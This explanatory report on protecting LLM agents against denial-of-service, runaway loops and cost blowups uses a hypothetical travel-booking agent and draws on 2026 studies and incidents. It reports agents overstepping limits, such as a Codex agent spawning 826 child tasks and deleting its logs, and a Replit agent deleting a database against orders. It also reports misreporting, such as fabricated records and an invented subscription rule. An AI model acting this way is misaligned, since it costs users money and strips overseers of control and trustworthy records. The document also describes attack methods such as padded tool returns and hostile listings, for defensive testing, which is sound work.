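If a whole run has a single cap, an attack on the first search can use up the money for everything after it. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) divides the task instead. Before the agent starts, the host fixes a list of subtasks and specifies which depend on which. The travel agent's list might be to choose a flight, choose a room, pay for each and send the confirmation.

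Each subtask gets only one token budget, even if the agent retries it, renames it or makes a new plan. The researchers set the budgets from ordinary runs, separately for each model and type of work. For each training task, they took the subtask that needed the most tokens, then found a level that covered 95% of those tasks. They adjusted this level by testing it on other tasks and added a 2% margin. They didn't count incomplete runs as normal use, because a run that stops early shows only the minimum it would have needed.

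The host, not the agent, decides when a subtask is finished. It checks a trusted record, such as the order database, and starts the next subtask only if the record confirms the result. It then replaces the old conversation with a short list of facts. A hostile tool therefore can't get more budget by reporting endless progress, and its padding doesn't carry over into later subtasks.

If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the host can try to recover it by restarting from facts the host has verified and leaving out the suspect text. All recoveries in a run share 10% of the total token cap and a maximum of three attempts. This allowance never refills, even after a successful recovery, so an attacker can't gain more tokens by causing more failures.

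Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 customer-service tasks, including airline and retail ones. They compared it with an agent that had the same list of subtasks but no budgets, checks or recovery. The defence made little difference on ordinary tasks. Qwen3.8-Flash completed 76% of them with or without it, using about 180,000 tokens per task. With the defence, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 86% instead of 83% and used 1.4% fewer tokens.

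The table shows the heaviest version of each attack on Qwen.

| Attack | Tokens without the defence | Tokens with it | Saving | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool return with 512 KB of padding | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 77% | Not stated | 3 points lower |
| Up to four added messages of 128 KB each | 274,700 | 212,800 | 23% | 57% | 43% |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5% | 43% | 48% |

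The defence worked best against a single oversized return, which a plain limit on return size might also have caught. It saved little on the error loops, partly because four false errors raised the undefended agent's use by only about 39,000 tokens, of which the defence removed 11,000. The test did not cover loops that continue for dozens of calls.

Under the heaviest context attack, the defence saved about 62,000 tokens per task, but success fell from 57% to 43%, a drop of roughly 18 of the 127 tasks. At $2 per million tokens, the saving would be about 12 cents a task. A travel company would usually lose more than that from a failed booking, so it might do better with larger budgets against this attack. With DeepSeek, success was also lower with the defence under the heaviest context and error attacks, although the defence still saved tokens.

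Recovery had a large effect despite its small allowance. Across all strengths of attack on Qwen, the defended agent completed 58% of tasks with recovery and 21% without it under the context attack, 64% and 23% under the oversized returns, and 55% and 31% under the false errors. The runs used less than 40% of the recovery allowance on average. A company that copies the budgets without the recovery could therefore leave most attacked customers without an answer.

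The method suits work that a host can check in a database, such as making a booking, but no record can confirm that an agent has found the most suitable hotel. The attacks also followed fixed patterns and didn't adapt to the budgets.

### When a limit or check fails

A limit depends on a working counter, and an approval depends on a service that may not respond. If either fails, the host must continue without it (fail open) or stop (fail closed).

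*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a service that approves or refuses agents' tool calls. Operators can be surprised that, if the service doesn't answer, its default setting lets the call run and records an alert, even for agents whose rules are supposed to be binding. The product's documentation recommends failing closed (blocking the call) for those agents, as does *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026).

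If the agent failed closed on every action, disabling the checking service would stop the whole agent. *AuthGuard-R*, a 2026 paper on robots controlled by language models, addresses this by approving a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or asking a person for help. The travel agent's equivalents would be telling the customer about the problem and passing the booking to an employee. For its other actions, whether to fail open or closed depends on how much harm a mistaken call would do and whether anyone could reverse it.

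**Search.** An unnecessary search costs a few cents at most and changes nothing at the hotel, while refusing a search may lose the booking. If the approval service is down, the host should usually let searches continue and record an alert. If the spending counter is down, the host needs a fallback, because otherwise an attacker could remove the limit by overloading the counter. The host could keep a count in its own memory and allow perhaps ten more searches, which would be enough to finish most bookings. After that, search should fail closed too.

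A wrong payment costs far more than a delayed one, so payments should fail closed. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) compared failing open with failing closed by deliberately causing faults in software that carries out agents' actions. When an action had no valid authorisation, the fail-open version carried it out in all 100 trials and the fail-closed versions in none. The simplest fail-closed version was no slower than the fail-open one.

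Refusing new payments doesn't show the host whether a payment it already sent went through if the reply was lost. Xu's most complete version recorded each action before sending it, gave it an idempotency key, and checked the target's records after a crash. It repeated none of 200 interrupted actions, while each of the simpler versions repeated 117. Without the records check, the software still repeated none, but in all 100 trials where the action had taken effect before the crash, it couldn't determine whether it had. The travel agent's host therefore needs that check even if the payment service accepts idempotency keys.

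This protection reduces availability. Xu's complete version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the fail-open one. It also did not mark an action as finished without a saved record, so 75 of 100 trials remained unresolved when faults prevented it from writing those records. The tests used alerts, support tickets and case files in a small database, so the figures may differ for payments. A travel company could use the slower method for two payments per booking, but would have no reason to use it for every search.

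**E-mail.** Nobody can recall an e-mail from a stranger's inbox, so the host should hold a message if it can't check the recipient or contents. Unlike a payment, a confirmation can usually wait a few minutes without harming the booking. The host can queue it, show the customer the booking number on screen, and send it when the check works again. If the model has reached its token cap, ordinary code can fill in a standard confirmation and send it to the address on the customer's account. A lost reply is also less serious than with a payment, because a second copy of a confirmation is only a nuisance. But an e-mail that asks a hotel to reserve a room needs the same care as a payment, because a second copy could reserve a second room.

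## Testing an agent before release

A cap protects the travel company only if no path through the agent's software bypasses it. A tester can list every path by which the agent can call itself, a tool or another agent, and check that each has a limit. The tester can then inject faults, put the system under heavy load, and compare the results with pass marks. The company should set the pass marks before the first test. Otherwise a team with a release date can easily accept whatever failure rate it has just measured.

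### Listing the paths and their bounds

An agent can start another round of work through several paths. The most obvious is the main loop, in which the model requests a tool and the host sends back the result. The travel agent's host also retries failed calls, prompts the model again when a reply is malformed, and resumes saved runs after a restart. A tool's server may request text from the host's model, and another agent may hand a task back. For each path, the tester records what starts another round, what stops it, and where the host keeps the count. If a path stops only when the model signals that the task is finished, the number of rounds has no limit.

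A limit can also cover too little. For example, two agents can each have a limit and still hand a task back and forth indefinitely. The same can happen inside one agent if its planner is limited to ten turns but its checker can send the plan back any number of times.

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can find such gaps. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, present a tool for this called IAL-Scan (the letters stand for "infinite agentic loop"). It works in five steps:

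1. It translates the program into a list of facts, such as loops, model calls, tool calls, additions to the history, limits and exits. Frameworks for building agents have different names for these things, and the list gives them a common vocabulary.
2. It connects the facts in a graph. This includes links that a framework creates without any visible call in the code, such as a tool result that automatically leads to another model call.
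3. It looks for cycles in the graph, and keeps those that a running agent can reach and that make costly calls or enlarge the history.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, reviews the doubtful cases. It can remove a cycle from the list but can't add one.

The researchers scanned 6,549 Python agent projects from GitHub. The first four steps produced 340 suspicious cycles in 264 projects, and the model reduced these to 74. Two of the researchers read the code and confirmed 68 of the 74 (91.9%), in 47 projects. The most common faults were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents (14). One fault was in an NVIDIA sample assistant. When its model returned neither text nor a tool request, the code prompted it again for a proper reply, with no limit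 on attempts.

In the six false reports, a limit existed but IAL-Scan couldn't trace it. One project, for example, relied on its framework's default of three iterations. The tool also missed some real faults. When the researchers gave the same 264 projects to a coding agent and to a model that read the files one by one, the extra alerts led to seven loops that IAL-Scan had not reported, so a clean scan doesn't prove that an agent will stop. The tool covers only Python and eight frameworks, and the researchers confirmed the faults by reading the code, without making the agents loop.

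The scan found the same 340 suspicious cycles in every run, but the model's review kept all 68 confirmed faults in the first run, 64 in the second and 60 in the third. The 264 projects averaged only 1.3 suspicious cycles each, so a company testing a single agent can skip the model's review and read the whole list.

### Limits that exist only in name

Searching the code for words such as "rate limit" is a poor substitute for tracing the loops. Zhang and colleagues audited 95 randomly chosen MCP projects and found such terms in 44 of them, but working limits in only 17. Of nine passages that seemed to limit spending, one did. Nine of the 17 projects limited steps, seven limited the rate of requests and five limited the size of the input. None had all four kinds of limit.

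A partial search can also miss real limits. The researchers had first scanned 3,830 repositories, usually reading only one file from each, and found a working limit in 1.9%. When they read all the code in the 95 repositories, they found working limits in 17 (17.9%), including 16 that the first scan had missed.

The host may supply the limits that the other 78 projects lack. The travel company can test its own host with a simulated server that has no limits.

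### Fuzzing for memory and disk

Fuzzing means feeding a program many varied inputs until one makes it fail. Ordinary fuzzers change inputs almost at random, which rarely works on an agent, because a request has to make sense before the agent will use the right tool. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes AgentDoS, a fuzzer built for agents. It searches the agent's code for places that store data in memory or on disk without a size limit. A language model then writes ordinary-looking requests intended to reach those places. AgentDoS measures how much memory or disk space each request uses, rewrites the most promising ones, and reports a vulnerability when the agent stops responding.

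The researchers tested 20 popular open-source agents, all running on GPT-4.1, and found 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of them. The table groups the vulnerabilities by when the agent releases the memory or disk space.

| When the agent releases it | How an attacker uses it up | Memory | Disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one request | A single very large request | 11 | 6 |
| At the end of the session | Repeated requests in one session | 5 | 0 |
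| Never | Repeated requests over many sessions | 0 | 14 |

One agent stopped each download after 30 seconds, which limited each file to about 300 megabytes, but it never deleted the files. At that size, 34 downloads would fill a 10-gigabyte disk. A cap on tokens wouldn't help much, because asking for a download takes few tokens.

The test machines were small, often with 4 gigabytes of memory and 10 of disk. A larger machine would survive more of the single large requests, but files that nobody deletes will eventually fill any disk. An attacker can also stop just short of the limit, so the next customer's ordinary request causes the failure and that customer appears responsible in the logs.

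Developers typically responded with stricter input checks, size limits, time limits and quotas. AutoGPT, which had seven of the 36 vulnerabilities, now limits each download to 100 megabytes and each task's folder to 1 gigabyte, and deletes the folder when the task ends. Fifteen of the 36 have numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Some developers told the researchers that tight limits can stop legitimate work, such as a literature review that needs many papers.

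AgentDoS took about six hours of processor time and $44 in model fees per agent. All 36 vulnerabilities it reported were real, but it probably missed many others. The researchers checked 103 of the places it had not reported, a 5% sample, and found two vulnerabilities. If the sample is typical, AgentDoS missed about 40 in total, roughly as many as it found. The researchers counted only the two from the sample as missed when they calculated its detection rate of 94.7%.

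The travel company can do a simpler version of this test without the fuzzer. It records free memory and disk space, runs a few hundred bookings with large attachments, closes the sessions and measures again. If free memory and disk space don't return to roughly their starting levels, something is accumulating.

### Injecting faults

Fault injection means deliberately making a tool or model call fail. The simplest method is to put a small program between the host and its tools that delays, alters or drops some calls and passes the rest through. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) does this with rules in a configuration file for model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, so testers can change the fault without changing the agent.

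The share of runs that finish is a poor measure of how well an agent copes with faults. Iannillo and colleagues injected faults into agents built with three frameworks and running on two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Depending on the framework and model, 88% to 97% of runs still finished, but the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Part of that drop was unavoidable, since most of the faults were permanent and no agent can get information from a tool that never works. The larger model kept no more of its normal score than the smaller one, so using a larger model may not solve the problem.

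The failures are also easy to overlook. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded normal runs and replayed them with one of 12 types of fault. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. The agents seldom crashed. More often they confidently used a wrong result, such as a week-old price, so the tester has to compare the final booking with a known correct answer. Replaying the recorded run also lets a developer check a fix against the same fault.

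Testers must also confirm that the fault occurred in each trial. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two faults that depended on the agent calling a particular tool took effect in 71% and 74% of trials, and the researchers excluded the rest. Suppose a fault occurs in 71% of trials and the agent handles it correctly in 60% of those. Counting the other trials as passes would raise the agent's measured success rate to 72%.

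Each tool call can have a fault, so a run with more calls is more likely to include one. If the chance of a fault is 10% per call, 52% of ordinary bookings, which take seven calls, will include at least one. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* uses the same random seeds for every version it compares, so that no version does better merely because it had fewer faults.

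*ReliabilityBench* (2026) records, for each fault, whether a retry can succeed. An agent that retries after both a brief timeout and an account suspension should therefore pass the timeout test and fail the suspension test.

### Six tests for the travel agent

Suppose the travel company limits each run to 150,000 input tokens and two minutes, each tool return to 5,000 tokens, and any failing call to two attempts. The expected behaviour and pass marks below are illustrative.

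| Fault | Expected behaviour | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Timeout:** the hotel search never answers | The host tries twice, then removes the tool for the rest of the run, and the agent tells the customer | At most two calls reach the supplier, and the agent doesn't pay for a flight |
| **Empty value:** the hotel search succeeds but returns an empty list | The agent says that it found no rooms, or tries a different search | No invented hotels, and at most two further searches |
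| **Endless pages:** every hotel result offers another page | The host refuses a fourth page, and the agent chooses from the first three | Never more than three pages, and at least 95% of bookings completed |
| **Oversized return:** the first flight search returns 125,000 tokens | The host shortens the return and tells the model that it has done so | The model never reads more than 5,000 tokens of it, and at least 95% of bookings completed |
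| **Duplicate tool name:** a new package adds a second "hotel_search", or a "hotels_search" | The host blocks the new tool until an employee approves it | Every hotel search reaches the intended supplier, whichever server connects first |
| **Circular tools:** the flight and hotel searches each tell the agent to check with the other | The host counts calls to both tools together, stops the run at its limit and tells the customer | No run exceeds either limit, no payment goes through, and every customer gets a message |

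The company should count calls at the supplier's end, since the host's log may record only one call when several layers of retries have made nine. The timeout test should also have a second version, in which a payment succeeds but the reply never arrives. The agent passes this version only if every run produces exactly one charge.

Ordinary code in the host enforces some of these marks, such as the token limits, so even one breach means the code has a bug. Others depend on the model, whose behaviour varies from run to run. If a fault never appears in n independent runs, its true rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). To show that the agent invents hotels in fewer than 1% of these cases, the company needs 300 runs without an invented hotel. At 12 cents each, those runs would cost $36. A limit of 0.1% would require 3,000 runs, which would cost $360.

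Testers should also run each test without the fault. If an agent completes 94% of bookings both with and without an oversized return, it has handled the oversized return well, and the failures have another cause that the company needs to fix.

Passing a public security benchmark doesn't replace these tests. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) compared six benchmarks with a catalogue of attacks drawn from 932 papers and found that none of the six tested for service disruption.

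### Loading the system

Load tests designed for chatbots can badly overestimate an agent's capacity. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) points out that most load generators for model servers send separate prompts. One request to an agent, however, leads to many model calls, each of which depends on earlier results. In *AgentPerfBench* (2026), a server running Llama 3.1 8B handled 13.5 chat requests a second but only 2.4 from a coding agent, and the median wait for the first token rose from 0.3 seconds to 11.7.

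Agents also reached the server's limit at a lower load than chat did. When the number of simultaneous requests rose from 200 to 320, throughput for chat typically grew by 11%. In most of the agent tests it barely changed, and in 15 of 66 it fell by more than 10%. A tester therefore has to keep raising the load until throughput stops growing, then raise it further to see whether throughput falls.

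The test must also last long enough for stuck requests to build up. Suppose the travel company receives its normal two requests a second, 5% of them get stuck for 20 minutes, and the host has no time limit. The ordinary bookings take up 57 of the 100 places, and the stuck ones fill another six every minute. After five minutes, 87 runs are open and customers notice nothing. The system fills up just after seven minutes, so a five-minute test would miss the problem.

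A reasonable test would run for half an hour at the normal rate, with some slow tools, and then at twice that rate. The system could pass the first part if 95% of unaffected bookings finish within a minute. At twice the rate it can't serve everyone, so it should pass if the host turns new customers away and still finishes the bookings it has started. The first part alone involves 3,600 bookings, which would cost about $430 in model input without caching. The company can save most of this by replaying recorded model replies, but it then needs a shorter test with the real provider to check the rate limits.

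### Why one result isn't enough

A single measure can make a serious failure look harmless. The table shows how four of the travel agent's failures would look if they affected 5% of its bookings. It assumes that every model call takes as long as in an ordinary booking, except in the slow-tool case.

| Failure | Input cost per affected booking | Time | Booking completed | Average open runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
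| None | $0.12 | 30 seconds | Yes | 60 |
| Forty-call attack, no cap | $5.00 | 150 seconds | Yes | 72 |
| Same attack, 150,000-token cap | $0.29 | 34 seconds | No | 60 |
| Wrong hotel tool | $0.06 | 19 seconds | No | 59 |
| Slow tool, no time limit | $0.12 | 20 minutes | Yes | 177 |

A company would conclude that the cap made the attack worse if it looked only at completed bookings, or that the cap had solved the problem if it looked only at cost. The wrong hotel tool does better than normal service in every column except completion. The slow tool completes the booking at no extra cost, but it needs far more places than the company has.

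Researchers' results can mislead in the same way. The *OTora* attack by Li and colleagues slowed a shopping agent more than tenfold, but reporting only accuracy would have hidden the slowdown.

The effort an attack requires affects how likely it is. The *ThinkTrap* prompts took little effort to find, and Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can keep sending them slowly even under strict commercial rate limits. By contrast, optimising a blocker document takes thousands of queries for each question.

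The damage also depends on capacity, so readers need to know the size of the small *ThinkTrap* server to interpret its collapse. According to Zhang and colleagues, Iyer and colleagues call in their audit for studies to report tokens, delay, fees, the attacker's budget and the defender's capacity together. With each of its own test results, the travel company can record what the attacker had to control and spend, and how many bookings the system could handle at the time.

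## Incidents in running products, and how to detect and recover from them

Agents have already run out of control in real products, in some cases costing tens of thousands of dollars. The best-documented cases involved no deliberate attack. Criminals have run up larger bills by stealing the keys to companies' model accounts.

### Runaway agents

With no attacker involved, an accounting agent at a global financial-services company cost its owner about $50,000 in less than an hour by calling paid cloud services more than 15,000 times. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells the case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The agent's job was to sort out anomalies in the company's ledger, and it could read and change the internal billing databases directly. When it reached a record with a corrupted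 null (a marker for a missing value), the formatting tool it called failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, and the loop disrupted live business transactions.

The calls cost an average of about $3.33 each, nearly 28 times the cost of the model input for one of the travel agent's ordinary bookings. Churchill recommends a limit that the software checks before every paid call. His example limit of 200 calls would have kept the bill to about $670. He also argues that adversarial testing couldn't have found the fault, because there was no adversary. Fault injection might have found it, since a tester can supply a corrupted value and a tool that always fails without imagining an attacker. If the agent had been able to propose corrections but not make them, the loop would still have wasted money but wouldn't have disturbed any transactions.

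In May 2026, another agent ran up a bill of $6,531.30 while trying to scan DN42, a hobby network whose members practise running internet infrastructure. Its operator had given it a deadline and full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent decided it needed five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers. Community members estimated a $5-a-month machine would have been enough. The agent then applied its set-up template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole system. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894.

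Nobody tricked this agent into renting the servers, but the network's members acted against it once it arrived. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes attempts to waste the agent's outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for, and to catch it in a tarpit, which keeps an automated visitor busy with worthless material. The community later banned the agent and limited participation to real people.

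One request to OpenAI's coding agent Codex may have cost even more. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* that on 10 July 2026 a user asked Codex to check a product's interface. The agent created 826 child tasks, switched to a more capable model, and went on to work on login systems, audits and releases. The user had set no spending limit and received no alert. Cross mentions no attacker and attributes the incident to a fault in a test version of the software.

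The $78,000 is an estimate, and it is hard to check because the agent deleted most of its logs. Cross also reports about 148 billion tokens for just 104 of the child tasks. Even if those tasks accounted for the entire bill, the price would have been only 53 cents per million tokens, so the count probably includes a lot of cached or double-counted text.

Agents have also harmed users without running up a large bill. Cohesity, a data-protection company, describes a support bot for the coding tool Cursor that invented a limit of one device per subscription when a user asked why they kept getting logged out. An employee corrected the claim three hours later, but it had already spread and Cursor had lost subscriptions. Cohesity also describes a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database after its user told it to freeze all changes. Docker reports a thirteen-hour outage in a production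 AWS environment where an agent had operator-level credentials, and dismisses a public denial. Neither company describes an attacker in these cases, and both sell products that protect against such failures.

### Stolen keys

A company's software identifies itself to a model provider with an API key, a kind of password. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at the company's expense, an attack security companies call LLMjacking. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that Mandiant and Google's threat researchers have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) gives an upper figure of $1 million.

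The victims of these thefts vary greatly in size. They include METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models (Woollacott, 2026, *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*), a three-person agency (InfoQ), and an Australian consultant (Tom's Hardware, *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*).

| Victim | How the attacker got in | Duration | Charges | Earlier warning or limit |
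|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Stolen API key | Unnoticed for weeks | $600,000 of credits, which METR wasn't paying for | None that worked in time |
| Three-person agency | Long-lived keys taken from a server | One day | $14,000 | Usual bill of $10 to $15 a month |
| Consultant | Forgotten key in a published project | Overnight | About $18,400 for more than 60,000 requests | $7 budget and $1,400 spending cap |

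These were deliberate attacks, but the thieves didn't have to mislead an agent. They sent requests straight to the provider, where a token cap in the victim's host would not have counted them, so the limits have to apply to the key. The agency's chatbot was meant to use Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest type of model, for less than $100, but its keys gave access to every model on the service. InfoQ recommends restricting each key to the models an application needs and using credentials that expire quickly.

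The motive also differs from that of a denial-of-service attack. A thief can profit by reselling access to the model that the victim pays for, whereas an attacker who hides text in a hotel listing to waste the travel company's tokens gains nothing from those tokens.

### Why accidents dominate the record

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, examined more than 7,200 public reports and verified 344 cases from September 2023 to May 2026 in which agents damaged an organisation. Of these, 188 (55%) involved no outside attacker. The other 156 weren't necessarily attempts to deny service, because Cyera also counts harms such as deleted databases and unauthorised financial operations.

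The small number of published attacks on agents is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. A $50,000 bill attracts attention, and an investigator can usually trace it to one run. A hotel review that makes the travel agent give up costs almost nothing and leaves a log that looks normal. Even if a company discovers the attack, it may have little reason to announce it.

The accidents do show that some companies let agents take expensive actions without a working limit. An attacker who could get a malformed value into the accounting ledger, perhaps through an invoice, might have caused the same loop. But an accident isn't evidence that anyone has the access or the motive to do this. The DN42 members had both, because an unwanted agent had come to them.

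### How often a whole booking succeeds

Much ordinary unavailability occurs without a runaway agent, because the components an agent depends on sometimes fail. The travel agent depends on six: its host, the model provider, flight search, hotel search, payment and e-mail. If each is up 99.5% of the time and their failures are independent, all six are up together about 97.0% of the time (0.995⁶). At 172,800 bookings a day, about 5,120 fail.

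Retrying each component once seems to solve the problem. If each attempt fails 0.5% of the time and the retry is independent of the first attempt, both fail only once in 40,000 times. All six components then succeed 99.985% of the time, and only 26 bookings a day fail.

However, a retry a few seconds later usually runs under the same conditions as the first attempt. A service that is up 99.5% of the time is down for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month. If those hours come as a single outage, nearly every retry during it will fail. If c is the chance that a retry fails after the first attempt has failed, the success rate for the booking is (1 − 0.005c)⁶.

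| Chance that the retry also fails | Bookings that succeed | Failed bookings per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent) | 99.985% | 26 |
| 10% | 99.70% | 518 |
| 50% | 98.51% | 2,576 |
| 90% | 97.33% | 4,613 |
| 100% (same as no retry) | 97.04% | 5,120 |

If nine in ten faults persist, retries save only about 500 of the 5,120 bookings. Roughly that share of faults persisted in the public MCP reports that Iannillo and colleagues classified.

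A backup service can have the same weakness. Suppose the company has two hotel suppliers, each available 99.5% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down 0.0025% of the time. If both rent servers from the same cloud provider, and its outages take them down together 0.3% of the time, customers lose hotel search for at least 120 times as long. The company should check what the two suppliers share before paying for the second.

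Shared failures can defeat a backup, but they do less harm among components that the booking always needs. If all six components always failed together, bookings would succeed 99.5% of the time instead of 97.0%, because six separate outages would become one.

The 97.0% figure also holds only if each component is either up or down for the whole booking. If 0.5% of individual calls fail at random, a booking with eight model calls and seven tool calls finishes without an error only 92.8% of the time. Retries work well against these brief errors, but retried payments need protection against a second charge. An operator can tell outages from random failures by checking whether errors come in clusters or are scattered through the day.

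### Signs of trouble

Cloud bills arrive too late to serve as an alarm. InfoQ reports that AWS billing data can lag by up to 24 hours and that AWS budget alerts use the same data. But AWS records an action, such as starting a server or calling a model, within minutes.

The host can react faster still because it makes the calls itself. The accounting agent made at least 250 calls a minute, so an alarm set at 100 calls per run would have gone off within 24 seconds, after about $330 of charges. The table lists signs that a host can measure without waiting for a bill.

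| Sign | What it often suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per completed task rises | Longer runs, lost caching, or runs that fail after spending money | Calls per run, cache hit rate and completion rate |
| Calls per run rise | A loop, a failing tool, or a tool that demands extra steps | Which tool accounts for the extra calls |
| Identical calls repeat | Retries of an action that can't succeed | The error message and the number of retry layers |
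| Context grows unusually fast | Padded or oversized tool returns | The size of each return and when it arrived |
| More users abandon tasks, or the agent does | A slow service, a false warning, a blocker document or the wrong tool | Which tool, hotel or document those runs share |

Stevens Institute of Technology distinguishes looping on a failed action from calls in the wrong format and from context overflow, in which the history grows so long that the agent loses the original instruction or runs out of room. All three can raise the cost per task, but a fix for one may not work for another. Shortening the history makes room in the context, which a better error message can't do, but it won't repair a tool that always fails.

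The cost per completed task is the best single measure of spending because it includes money spent on failures. For the travel agent, it is normally 12 cents of model input without caching. If 5% of bookings turn into forty-call runs, it rises to 36 cents, or to 13.5 cents if the 150,000-token cap stops those runs. If 5% of bookings go to the wrong hotel tool instead, it rises to only 12.3 cents, so the company would need to watch the completion rate to catch the problem.

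A high cost can also go unquestioned for a long time because the result is worth more. PostHog's *How we caught our AI agent embezzling tokens* describes an installation agent that cost $6.67 per run. Nobody had questioned this because it was a low price for a new customer, but it was expensive for an installation program. The developers then traced the tokens through the agent's set-up call and main loop. An operator should compare an agent's cost with similar earlier runs as well as with the value of the sale.

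The host should count identical calls across the whole run, not just consecutive ones. Some repetition is normal, such as checking several times whether a payment has cleared.

Company-wide totals can hide an attack on one hotel. Suppose customers start 7,200 bookings an hour and 2%, or 144, normally end without a booking. A false warning then appears in one hotel's listing, and 20 of the 25 customers who ask about that hotel in an hour get no booking. The company's total rises to about 164, a level that chance alone would produce in roughly one hour out of twenty. But that hotel normally loses only one booking every two hours, so 20 in one hour is unmistakable. The company should break down abandoned tasks by tool and by the source of the text the agent reads.

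### Telling an attack from a fault or a surge

An operator often has to act before knowing the cause of an incident. Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026) is a practice exercise about a fictional company that sells hotel reservation software. Its support agent begins changing the records of 19 customers, using a credential that should have expired months earlier. The agent may be broken, a customer may have tricked it with a support ticket, or an outsider may have its credential. Revoking the credential would stop the changes in all three cases, so the team can do that first and investigate afterwards.

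For the investigation, a useful clue is what the affected runs share.

| Cause | Number of requests | Calls per run | What the affected runs share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge in use | High | Normal | Often a season, sale or news event |
| Fault | Normal at first | Suddenly high or low | A tool, or a new version of the software |
| Hostile page or document | Normal | High or low | The same text in the context |
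| Hostile tool | Normal | High or low | The same supplier, perhaps only for some customers |
| Hostile user | High from a few accounts | Often high | Accounts or unusually similar requests |
| Stolen key | Normal in the host's logs | Normal in the host's logs | Nothing, but the provider bills for calls the host never made |

Several of these can happen together. For example, a holiday surge may overload a hotel supplier, whose errors then make each run longer. Checking which change came first helps. If bookings doubled at 9:00 and calls per run rose at 9:20, the surge probably caused the errors.

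A congestion trap would also look like a surge, but the operator could check whether customers had named the crowded hotel themselves. If most had asked only for a cheap room in Lisbon, and their agents had all read the same notice about that hotel, the notice probably caused the surge.

When one text looks suspicious, the company can replay an affected booking with and without it, using simulated payments. If the agent gives up in 18 of 20 runs with the text and in one of 20 without it, the text is the cause. The company should then keep the text away from the agent, even if someone wrote it innocently. Intent matters later, when the company decides whether to ban a supplier or contact the police.

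Detecting and recovering from incidents requires reliable logs. The Codex user recovered about 2,550 old conversation threads, but these contained only basic details, not the agent's steps. The host should send its logs to a separate system that the agent can't access and where the host can add records but not delete them.

### Recovering in the right order

Suppose the travel company finds that a hotel listing is sending bookings into long loops. It can recover in five steps:

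1. Stop new work. The host queues new customers and lets healthy runs finish. It stops the looping runs, along with any child tasks they have started. If an agent can rent servers, someone must shut those down too, because stopping the DN42 agent alone would have left its servers running and charging.
2. Isolate the input or tool. The host blocks the listing, keeps a copy for the investigation and removes the text from saved runs. Otherwise a restart could bring the problem back, as happened in the 2023 flight-plan failure. If the company suspects a stolen key, it revokes the key at the provider.
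3. Establish which payments and e-mails went through. An employee or a program checks the payment service's and e-mail provider's own records. Asking the agent isn't enough. Cohesity reports that the Replit agent fabricated 4,000 user records after deleting the database.
4. Resume from a verified state. Each booking restarts with a fresh context that contains only confirmed facts, such as the customer's dates and the flight already paid for. A separate allowance for recovery, as in *Bounded Autonomy*, keeps the repairs from becoming another loop.
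5. Compensate users. The company contacts everyone affected, including customers whose bookings failed without an obvious error.

The third step is urgent for only a few bookings. The travel agent normally has 60 open runs. If each model call takes equally long, about 22 of those runs are for customers who have already paid for a flight, and seven or eight of those customers have no room yet. The table gives a reasonable response to each situation.

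| What the outside records show | What the company does |
|---|---|
| No payment | Restarts the booking if the customer still wants it |
| Flight paid, no room | Has an employee find a room, or cancels the flight if the customer prefers |
| Flight and room paid, no e-mail | Sends a standard confirmation |
| Payment unclear | Blocks further payments and checks again later |

The host shouldn't then admit everyone at once. If two requests arrive each second and it turned customers away for half an hour, 3,600 requests could be waiting. With 100 places and 30 seconds per booking, it can finish 3.33 bookings a second. That is 1.33 more than arrive, so clearing the queue would take 45 minutes. The company can shorten this by asking waiting customers whether they still want to book, since many will have gone elsewhere. It should also check prices again before paying, because a room found an hour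 earlier may cost more or be gone.

Compensation can cost far more than the wasted tokens. Refunding one $200 flight costs as much as the tokens for 40 runaway bookings at $5 each. An operator may recover some of its own loss from its provider, but it can't count on this when budgeting. AWS reduced the DN42 bill by 71%, and Cross reports that OpenAI promised refunds after an investigation into overbilling in September 2026.

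### Reduced service and human fallback

Switching off an agent stops the damage but can also stop the business. An expert interviewed by Cyber Security News argues that a company must plan how it will serve clients and earn revenue until it can restore the AI. The travel company can reduce the service in stages, depending on which part has failed:

| What has failed | What the company can still offer |
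|---|---|
| One hotel supplier | Normal booking through the other supplier |
| Checks on payments | Search by the agent, with an employee approving each payment |
| The model or its provider | An ordinary search and payment form, without an agent |
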